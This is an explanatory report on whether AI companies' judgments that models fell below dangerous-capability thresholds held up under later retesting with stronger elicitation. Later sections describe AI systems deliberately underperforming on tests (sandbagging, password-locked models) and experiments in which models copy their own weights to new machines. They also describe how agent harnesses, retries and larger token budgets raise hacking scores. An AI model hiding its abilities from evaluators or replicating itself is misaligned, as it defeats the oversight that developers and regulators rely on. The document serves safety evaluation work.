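# Retrospective checks on whether below-threshold AI capability determinations held up

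## What a below-threshold determination claims and what would contradict it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test new ones for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Testers look mainly for the ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, break into computer systems, and speed up AI research. Many of these companies have also published safety frameworks that define thresholds in advance, which are the levels of ability at which they would apply stronger safeguards. A determination is the published judgment, by the developer or an outside evaluator, on whether a particular model has reached a threshold. It usually appears in a system card, the document a developer issues with a new model to report its tests and results. Most determinations to date have put the model below the threshold.

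*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic's first framework tied each capability level to a set of required safeguards, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. A below-threshold determination keeps such a promise from taking effect. Lawmakers have also begun to rely on these frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) cite a California statute that fines large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. People keep using and studying a model long after its release, so new evidence continues to emerge on whether the developer judged it correctly.

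### How a developer reaches a determination

Each threshold is a short written description. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the baseline is unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set its first threshold for such weapons at a model that gives actors with low to medium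 resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than with their other resources.

None of the three wordings contains a score, so somebody has to decide what counts as meaningful, significant or severe. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it leaves "meaningful" assistance to judgment. This is normal in the field. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks and found all of them below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, often because the thresholds use subjective words without a measurable condition.

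OpenAI has described in some detail how it gets from test scores to a determination. It runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a result set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the actual capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which means slower and more expensive work such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts. If the automated scores stay under their indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation. A below-High determination also ordinarily means that versions OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from the model need no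 additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability.

Anthropic leaves more to judgment and says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Its experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. Anthropic separately analyses any new public model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

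When Anthropic (2026) announced in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold it then had for automated AI research, it added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A developer may also say only that it cannot rule a threshold out, as OpenAI did in August 2026 about "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High, in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, at High and below Critical, so a model can be above one threshold and below the next. By September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It was still applying its April 2025 framework, although it had said two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*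 (2026), that it would revise that framework.

### Four claims in one sentence

A reader of a system card can take at least four claims from the sentence "This model does not reach the High threshold," and different evidence bears on each.

The narrowest is the score claim: in this test, run this way, the model scored below the cutoff.

The elicitation claim goes further. It is that no relevant actor could bring out substantially more of what a model can do than the testers did with their prompts, tools, training, attempts and computing budget. Which actors are relevant depends on the threat the company is considering and how it releases the model. OpenAI therefore aims to test with the strongest settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best supporting software available at the time. It would add fine-tuning if it planned to release the model's weights. Anthropic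 made a rougher elicitation claim in October 2024. It disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step, but said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

The duration claim is that the model will stay below the threshold until its next assessment. Companies seldom state this claim, but their rules have depended on it. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep the lighter safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic's first policy had specified a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin between a model that passes its tests and one that would be dangerous. The company conceded in 2024 that its techniques could not confidently predict such a buffer, and that it had relied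 on rough predictions in one domain.

The last claim, the risk claim, is that releasing the model is unlikely to lead to serious harm. That depends on the model's capability, but also on access controls, monitoring and the number of people who want to do harm. Anthropic's current policy separates risk from capability by requiring a Risk Report to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and also to discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold.

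A hypothetical model, Heron, shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Its developer's threshold is the ability to break into well-defended corporate networks without human guidance. As a proxy, the developer uses 40 simulated intrusion tasks, with a cutoff of 20. Heron solves 14, and in March the developer reports in the system card that the model is below the threshold. The next assessment is due in September.

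In May an engineer discovers that the grading script had marked eight successful runs as failures. The true score was 22, above the cutoff, so the score claim is false. In July an outside group retests Heron using only methods that were public in March, but with more attempts at each task and more room for the model to work. Heron solves 31 tasks, so the elicitation claim is false too. The same group also tests Heron on full-sized, well-defended networks, and it fails every time. The headline sentence of the system card therefore remains true, even though two of the claims behind it are false. In August a programmer publishes a new harness, software that plans a model's steps, stores its notes and runs its tools. With this harness Heron breaks into the defended networks unaided, a month before the next assessment, so the duration claim is also false.

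The three discoveries do not contradict the risk claim. Since March the developer has offered Heron only to 200 vetted firms, on its own servers, where it monitors for intrusion attempts and blocks them. None of the discoveries is evidence about whether those controls work. Conversely, a model may be below every threshold by any test and still do a great deal of damage, if the company set the thresholds too high or if millions of people use the model for harms smaller than the ones the thresholds describe.

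### Why a test gives a lower bound

The July retest raised Heron's score although the model had not changed, and later evidence on a fixed model very often has this form. Write *C* for the best performance that any relevant actor could get from the model, and *S* for the best performance the testers got with the methods they tried. The testers' methods are among the methods that exist, so *S* cannot exceed *C*. If *S* reaches the threshold, *C* has reached it too, so one genuine success can refute a below-threshold determination. No number of failures can prove the determination, because *C* may have reached the threshold even when *S* stays below it.

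OpenAI accepts the point in its framework, which describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The distance between *S* and *C* can be large. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which one fixed model passed between about 20% and about 80% of the same 89 computer tasks, depending on which publicly ranked harness it ran in. With a cutoff of 50%, a tester using the weakest harness would have reported that the model was well below the threshold. The model itself may also hold back under test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging as an area for further research and proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

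A model's success contradicts a below-threshold determination only if it is real and demonstrates the capability the threshold describes. A grading error, an answer memorised in training, or a lucky run on a handful of tasks does not count. Most tests measure a stand-in for the capability, so success on them may not contradict the determination.

A model's failure on a capability test lowers the probability that it is dangerous, by an amount that depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of meeting the threshold before testing, and that the tests never give a false alarm. If the testers' methods would detect 90% of models that meet the threshold, a low score reduces that chance to about 2.4%. If they would detect only half, it reduces the chance to about 11%. Because the meaning of a low score depends on the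 quality of the elicitation, a system card that reports the score without describing the elicitation leaves out most of what a reader needs.

### Five outcomes

Later evidence can leave a determination in one of five conditions. The right-hand column illustrates each condition with the Heron example, changing its details where necessary.

| Outcome | Meaning | In Heron's case |
|---|---|---|
| Held up | A serious later check failed to contradict the determination. | In July outsiders try hard with March's methods, and Heron still cannot enter defended networks. |
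| Unsupported | Nobody has shown the conclusion to be false, but the stated evidence could not establish it. | In May the corrected score turns out to be above the cutoff on which the developer relied. |
| Overturned | Later evidence shows that the same model, as people could use it when the developer made the determination, met the threshold. | Suppose instead that the July group had got into the networks with March's methods. |
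| Lapsed | The determination was true when made and stopped being true because of later tools or techniques. | In August the new harness gets Heron over the threshold. |
| Unresolved | Nobody has seriously re-tested the model, or the threshold was too vague or has changed too much to score. | Suppose nobody had looked again, or nobody could agree on what "well-defended" meant. |

By the lower-bound argument, "held up" can only mean that a capable person looked for a contradiction and did not find one, so the verdict is only as strong as the search. A verdict also needs a date, because it can change. Heron's determination was unsupported in May, held up in July and lapsed in August. Two labels can also apply to the same determination. A careless determination that later passes a serious check has held up, though it was unsupported when the developer published it, and passing the check does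 not fix the original reasoning.

### Hard cases

Whether the August harness overturns the March determination or only shows that it lapsed depends on what went into the harness. If it rests on a technique nobody had in March, then nobody could have used Heron that way at the time, and the determination lapsed. If the programmer only combined retries, a longer working budget and a standard debugger, all of which any competent attacker already had, then Heron met the threshold on the day of its release. In that case the determination is overturned, even though the proof came in August. Rebuilding the harness from parts that were public in March and running Heron again would show which is true. Few people will do this, so some cases will stay in dispute.

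A determination can lapse without anyone having made a mistake, but the published statement is then false, which raises the question of who has to correct it. OpenAI's framework answers this in part. It calls for a new review when the company significantly changes how it offers an existing model, such as by allowing customers to fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if the old report no longer reasonably applies. The framework's examples don't include a harness published by an outsider. For that situation, OpenAI undertakes to monitor advances in elicitation and to reassess its evaluations "as needed".

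If a model later passes a proxy test, the developer loses its stated evidence for the below-threshold determination. This leaves the determination unsupported, but overturning it requires showing that the model has the ability the threshold describes. Suppose the only later finding about Heron were that it passed 31 of the 40 tasks. That would not overturn the determination, because the tasks were a proxy and the threshold concerns real networks. OpenAI's own rules similarly treat a score over the cutoff as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold and a possible reason for a deep dive.

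A below-threshold determination can be checked only if people agree on what it describes. One route to OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity is a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, "including by automating" complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework, criticizes this wording as vague and says models might boost human hackers enormously before they automate anything. For example, a model might make every hacker ten times faster but be unable to do anything alone. A strict reader would put this model below the threshold because it automates nothing, while a reader who stressed the word "including" would put it above. More testing would not settle whether a below-High determination was correct, because the two readers already agree on every fact about the model.

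If a company rewords a threshold between the determination and the check, the fair rule is to score the determination against the wording in force when the company made it. The new wording can make a correct determination look like an error if the company has since lowered the threshold, or hide an error if the company has raised it. In some cases there is no new wording. In April 2025 OpenAI removed its "low" and "medium" levels, dropped persuasion from the framework, and split its category for model autonomy into three, of which only self-improvement kept formal thresholds. Earlier judgments in those categories have no current counterpart, so a scorer has to check whether the old text was precise enough to test.

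Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online, several with the changes marked, so outsiders can see that it clarified its threshold for AI research in April 2026 and revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. Stelling and colleagues found revisions elsewhere that weakened commitments with no clear justification, and observed that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat without change logs.

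### What could have been known

All five outcomes concern the determination itself and do not settle whether the people who made it did their work well. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Once the August harness exists, for example, it seems obvious that somebody would build it. The fair standard is what the developer knew, or could have found out with reasonable effort, on the day it decided.

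By that standard, a developer can be blameless when a determination is overturned, if the decisive method was public but obscure, and can be negligent even when a determination holds up. Anthropic itself called the techniques missing from its early evaluations basic, so if a later test with step-by-step prompting had overturned one of those results, the company could not have claimed that the technique was unknown at the time. It could have said that of a technique invented a year later.

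Even then, the excuse has limits. A company that writes in its own framework that elicitation keeps improving should expect further improvement, even if it can't predict how much, so it should allow some margin for progress it can foresee in outline. Anthropic's policy includes a limited retrospective review. When the company starts using certain models internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must discuss how it made those decisions and whether they still appear reasonable given noteworthy information that has emerged since. This is useful, but it mixes what people knew at the time with what they learned later. Separating the two requires also recording the date each decisive tool or technique became available.

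## Running the same tests again with stronger elicitation

The most direct check on a low score is to give the same model the same test again, using better methods. If the score rises, the first testers missed something the model could already do. Most of the published examples come from cybersecurity and AI research, where a computer can grade the answers. In several of them, the score more than tripled. The reruns weakened the testers' reasoning more than their conclusion that the model was below the threshold, because the tests were only proxies for the capabilities the threshold describes.

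### Meta's tests and Project Naptime

In April 2024 Meta published *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests, alongside its Llama 3 models. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) asked language models to exploit flaws in short programs, most of them randomly generated so that the models could not have memorised the answers. On the "buffer overflow" tasks, in which an overlong input overwrites neighbouring memory, most models scored zero and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05, where 1.0 is a complete success. The team concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence "in their present states".

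Meta reasoned as developers do when they use a rule-out test, though it was not applying a formal threshold. Developers choose such a test because they take a model's failure on it as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, ran the tests again. They thought Meta had made the tasks unrealistically hard. Meta's prompt gave the model a whole source file and required a single answer in a fixed format, with no room to reason or try anything out. Human security researchers work by guessing, testing and correcting, and Glazunov and Brand's system, Naptime, let the model do the same. It could reason at length, look up parts of the code, write and run small programs, watch the target program run, and send its answer to an automatic checker. The model could make up to 20 separate attempts of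 up to 16 steps each.

GPT-4 Turbo's buffer overflow scores show how much each change contributed:

| Method | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, rerun by Project Zero | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Retries alone helped only a little. All the successes under Meta's prompt were partial, and Glazunov and Brand expected its scores to level off at about 0.50 however often the model tried. A single attempt with tools and room to reason scored 0.71, and retries then closed the remaining gap. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying that the task was to exploit a flaw, which Meta's prompt had not mentioned, the score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over 20 attempts.

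A second group of tasks, on more varied memory flaws, shows that a rerun can also give inflated results. The best published score on these tasks was 0.24, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76 with Naptime. But Glazunov and Brand had also installed a better crash detector, which alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32. They then found that many of the programs contained an unintended shortcut. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell to 0.55, which is still more than four times its score on the corrected tasks with Meta's prompt.

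The rerun overturned the reasoning behind Meta's rule-out, which left Meta's conclusion about real attacks unsupported but not disproved. Glazunov and Brand thought that these tools needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers. Every test program was small and certain to contain a flaw, whereas much of the real work is finding the right place to look in a large system.

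In July 2024, Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) acknowledged that Naptime had achieved scores up to 20 times better and listed stronger elicitation as future work. Yet Meta tested the new Llama 3 405B on small exploitation tasks without extra tools or more complex agent designs, and concluded that language models still did not provide "dramatic uplift". The paper disclosed this limitation and included other evidence, such as a trial in which people attempted hacking challenges with the model's help. But Meta had less excuse in July than in April, because by then it knew how large the elicitation gap on such tasks could be.

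### The InterCode-CTF rerun

Many hacking tests are "capture the flag" (CTF) puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to recover a hidden piece of text. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 such puzzles from a practice site for high-school students. In March 2024 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of the 81 it attempted, and suggested that the model's hacking ability was low. That December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024), a paper from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported a score of 81 out of 85.

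The rise from 29% to 95% reflects other changes as well as stronger elicitation. Palisade tested OpenAI's models instead of Gemini 1.0, including o1-preview, which came out six months after DeepMind's paper, and kept a few puzzles that DeepMind had excluded. Palisade's results for GPT-4o allow a fairer comparison. Under limits close to those of the original benchmark, with ten actions, one attempt and a shortened record of what it had already done, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 puzzles. It solved 79 when Palisade gave it standard hacking software, a fuller record, up to 30 turns, five attempts, and instructions to plan and to reason before each action. Using o1-preview to write the plan added only two more.

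No single component explains the improvement. When Palisade removed them one at a time, the agent still solved 77 puzzles with ten turns instead of 30, 78 without the additional software, and 73 without a feature that kept its commands in the correct format. The team described its methods as simple and well known, which suggests that earlier testers could have used them, as could a competent attacker.

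Memorisation may have inflated the scores. The puzzles had been public since 2023, and Palisade noticed an agent occasionally submitting flags that belonged to other puzzles. The team then told the agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. Without those nine puzzles, the best agent still solved at least 72 of the other 76. This check does not rule out further inflation, because a model can benefit from having seen a solution that it cannot recite. Turtayev and colleagues believe that the training data included part of the benchmark, but that the improvement from better elicitation is real.

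Palisade's result shows that low hacking ability cannot be inferred from low InterCode scores, at least for OpenAI's models. It does not test DeepMind's judgment of Gemini 1.0, because Palisade did not rerun that model. Even a perfect score would not have put Gemini 1.0 over a threshold, since no company sets its threshold at the level of high-school puzzles.

### AI research tasks and repeated attempts

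RE-Bench is a set of difficult research engineering tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. On each task, a score of 0 matches the starting solution and 1 matches an expert's. In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported an average of 0.24 on a modified subset of four tasks, up from 0.21 for its previous model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from that previous model on the same subset, which is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's result and ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models.

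Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because the two organisations used different technical infrastructure. Some of the 0.30 gap may therefore come from differences unrelated to effort, so it does not measure how much Anthropic under-elicited the model. But the caveat also weakens the score as evidence of safety. If infrastructure can move a result from a fifth to half of the way to expert performance, a reader learns little about the model from Anthropic's comment that 0.24 was "well below human performance".

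This does not overturn Anthropic's determination about automated AI research. The company considered the threshold ruled out if the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Its main evidence was a 23% success rate on 42 hard programming problems, against a cutoff of 50%. RE-Bench was a supporting test, and even METR's score of 0.51 would have put the older model well below an expert.

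Google DeepMind produced a larger change by rescoring its results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, without changing the model. It first reported a RE-Bench score of about 0.15, counting one attempt per task, and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by counting several. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists 0.73.

Extra attempts can greatly increase the chance that a model solves a task at least once. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 80%.

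The assumption of independence rarely holds across a whole benchmark. In Palisade's experiments, GPT-4 solved 47% of the puzzles on one attempt. If it had had an independent 47% chance of solving each puzzle on every attempt, it would have solved nearly all of them within ten attempts. It solved only 62%, because it could solve some puzzles almost every time and others almost never. Retries help most on tasks that a model solves some of the time.

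Repeated attempts also help only if somebody can recognise a success and if failures do little harm. A researcher who wants faster code can time ten versions and keep the best. Someone following ten different laboratory protocols may not learn for weeks which worked, if any. An intruder who fails nine times may alert the defenders.

RE-Bench awards graded scores, so the calculation for success rates does not apply directly to Google's figures, but the effect is similar. If five hypothetical attempts scored 0, 0, 0, 0.10 and 0.65, their average would be 0.15 and the best would be 0.65. A company trying to speed up its research would get something closer to the best score, because it could run all five and discard four. The later technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) puts the model's best solutions at between 50% and 125% of the score of the best expert-written ones, so the model beat the experts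 on at least one task. Google still judged that the model had not reached its threshold for AI research. That may well be right, since automating research takes more than doing well on separate tasks with clear scores. But the original 0.15 was a badly misleading measure of how far the model was from expert performance.

The rescoring also matters for Google's safety margin. Google compares results with "alert thresholds" that it sets well below the dangerous levels. If a model stays under an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of tests will stay under the dangerous level. The margin therefore has to cover both the progress of later models and any error in measuring the current one. Counting attempts differently closed more than half of the gap between the starting solution and the expert's, so the margin leaves less room for progress than it appears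 to.

Companies have not settled on one way to count successes over repeated attempts. In its Claude 3.7 Sonnet tests, Anthropic allowed up to 30 attempts at most of its hacking challenges but averaged over attempts on programming problems. It had previously planned to count an AI research task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. In one of the tests it did use, removing near-duplicates from a data file, the model succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, or 13%, and so fell short of the 20% cutoff. If the trials were independent, a user who tried ten times would have had about a 76% chance of at least one success, so the model would probably have passed under the earlier rule.

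These choices would do less harm if companies explained them and stated which results would have changed their minds. Their reports usually list scores and then a conclusion, with little to connect the two. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It describes them as among the most detailed available, but finds all three weak at listing the conditions of elicitation. An outsider who wants to know whether a low score reflects the model or the test often has to run the test again.

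### Larger token budgets

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on one attempt, partly to save money. This token budget seldom mattered much until late 2025, because models tended to lose track of their work and stop making progress well before it ran out.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular found that this had changed. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), each organisation ran part of its private set of hacking tasks on models released before November 2025 and on models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the record of earlier work so the model could keep track of more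 of it.

Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models. Both older and newer models did better with more tokens, but the newer ones kept improving for longer and could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. Each doubling of the budget raised the models' success rate by roughly the same amount. AISI gave the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold.

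AISI noted that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to give precise success rates, and that all the tasks were in cybersecurity. It also could not fully separate the models' contribution from that of the software around them, and it cited work by METR suggesting that the gains might not continue at high budgets in all areas of software engineering.

A second study later in the year, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, addressed part of that concern by testing models on cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare with gradually larger token budgets. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two software benchmarks by about 25%. Budgets of up to 5 million tokens improved results on a test of difficult academic questions by about 22%. On a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled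 off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that more compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

In the same study, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it. The comparison covered 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks, using 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, and 211 of METR's software tasks, using 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025. Token use rose with the time a person needs, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's work. A fixed token budget is therefore most likely to run out on the longest tasks, which tend to be the ones most relevant to a threshold about autonomous attacks. No model on a budget of less than 30 million tokens completed AISI's simulated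 attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours.

AISI compared generations of models by their "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. Older models gained less, and the trend in time horizons across the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task collection.

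A fixed-budget test therefore understates the capabilities of new models most. This is worse than a constant error because developers often judge a new model by comparing it with an older one they already found to be below the threshold. If the same small budget limits the new model more than the old one, the difference between them looks too small.

Stronger elicitation can change forecasts considerably. AISI had earlier estimated, using budgets of 2.5 million tokens, that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. If that figure described the past year's models, a trend 60% steeper would mean a doubling about every 2.9 months. Over six months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.4 under the first estimate and 4.1 under the second. A developer that relied on the first could easily conclude, wrongly, that its next model would stay below a threshold.

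Larger budgets also affect the verdict on an old determination differently from new tools, because an attacker who uses more tokens needs no new technique. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attempted two simulated networks. Moving from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off and no technical skill needed from the operator. In the March study, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, and less than $60 for the most expensive. A determination is overturned if the model crosses the threshold merely because somebody spends $60 instead of $5, since anyone could have done that on the day of release. It has lapsed if the attack was far too expensive then and became affordable when prices fell.

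Testers cannot raise budgets without limit, since they have to repeat many tasks many times. Irregular proposes watching the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything, falls as successes appear, and rises again when most of the extra tokens go into hopeless attempts. The lowest point is a sensible guide to what an ordinary user would pay, but a poor one to the most a model can do, because an attacker with a valuable target will pay well above the cheapest rate. For a below-threshold determination, it would be more useful to know whether the success rate was still rising when the testers stopped increasing the budget.

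### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

Better tools and larger budgets do not change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also change its weights by training it further, so a determination about such a model has to take this fine-tuning into account.

OpenAI tried this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers acted as an attacker would, using what they called malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model not to refuse requests, then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser and, separately, on hacking puzzles. OpenAI reported that even these versions performed worse overall than its closed model o3, which it had placed below the High threshold in both areas. It concluded that an attacker could not fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach that threshold.

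METR reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of them as adopted, while METR's own table shows eight. METR considered six of the 17 urgent, including training on biology data closer to the tests and showing how scores changed with more computing power. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those six and part of the other.

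The unfinished recommendation was to state clearly which results would put a model at High. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally for biology before testing, but it did not disclose them or explain why it chose them. This makes the comparison with o3 hard to interpret, because a model that scores below o3 is below High only if OpenAI classified o3 correctly, and outsiders could not check that. METR noted that o3 had already exceeded the expert baseline in three of four biology tests, so its classification depended heavily on the fourth.

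The exercise also assumed an attacker with limited resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and releases the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI had put this case outside the scope of the review. OpenAI also cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so people can keep applying new fine-tuning methods to the same model. OpenAI's test is much stronger evidence than a low score from prompting alone, but the determination would count as having held up only if an outside group repeated the fine-tuning, preferably with more data and computing than OpenAI assumed, and failed to get the model to the High threshold.

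### Self-replication

The dispute over self-replication was about what the test measured, not, as in the earlier cases, how much a higher score mattered. In December 2024 Xudong Pan, Jiarun Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had crossed the "red line" of copying themselves. OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for their own leading models. The Fudan team said it had followed the companies' methods with two weaker open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Using software that let the models plan and run commands, the Llama system created a separate running copy of itself in 50% of trials and the Qwen system did so in 90%.

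The systems in the test had access to their own weights and a computer on which to run them. A model trying to spread without its developer's permission would first have to obtain both. The test therefore differs from the threshold, which weakens the result as an argument against the companies. If the two were the same, the argument would be strong even though the team had not tested the companies' models, because a stronger model should be able to do what a weaker one can, given the same tools.

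In AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and other resources, obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new computers, and continuing to run there for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 groups when they counted only the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent computers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly.

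The two results are compatible. Fudan demonstrated one step in the chain, while AISI asked about the whole chain, including the steps that banks, cloud companies and security staff would resist. AISI's reading is closer to the danger that autonomy thresholds are meant to capture, because an owner can switch off a copy running on a machine they control. Fudan's result still counts somewhat against the companies. If a developer had relied on the model's failure to start a copy of itself, that evidence was too weak, regardless of what the model could do about banks and cloud providers. The results did not overturn the companies' determinations, which could be scored properly only if the companies had said in advance which steps a model had to complete.

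### Capabilities hidden on purpose

In all these reruns, testers looked for capabilities that earlier tests had missed because of poor tools, small budgets or too few attempts. A model that deliberately underperforms is a harder problem, because nobody knows what score it should get. Researchers have therefore built models with a known ability, trained them to conceal it, and measured how much of that ability other methods recover.

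In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues tested elicitation on "password-locked" models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples was often enough to restore full performance without the password. It often restored other locked skills too, including some behind a different password. When the researchers could grade answers but had no good examples to train on, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, often worked but was less reliable. That is a serious limitation if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who would have to write the examples.

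Simple prompting gives less assurance. In 2025 Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods on models with more robustly hidden abilities. Prompting recovered the abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning did so on a programming task. In December 2025 AISI made the exercise adversarial. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Prompting did not consistently bring out the hidden abilities, but training on a single correct example of the task restored the underperforming models to full performance.

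The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters for a below-threshold determination, because the first score was too low whether the model had hidden an ability or the testers had failed to find it.

In all three experiments, people had trained the models to conceal their capabilities, and a little more training removed the concealment. A model that learned to underperform by itself might be harder to correct. Outside testers also often lack the access needed for fine-tuning. When testers have only prompted a closed model, a low score is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent than a low score after fine-tuning.

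## Checking biology determinations against experts and novices

Anyone with enough computing budget can rerun a hacking test, but biology determinations are harder to check. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds describe what a person with little training could make in a laboratory with a model's help, which can't be determined from the model's test scores alone. Some researchers compare the model's answers with those of expert biologists. By that measure, several models had already reached the threshold when the companies judged them to be below it. Other researchers give the model to novices and record what they can do. Their results cast doubt on whether any model had reached the threshold even when the companies began to act as if one had.

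### From medium to High at OpenAI

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its models trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Under its framework at the time, OpenAI rated a model "medium" if it gave existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, and "high" if it enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create one. A month after the release, Luca Righetti explained on the blog Planned Obsolescence that a medium rating required nothing special of OpenAI, while a high rating would have barred release until extra safeguards had brought the risk back down.

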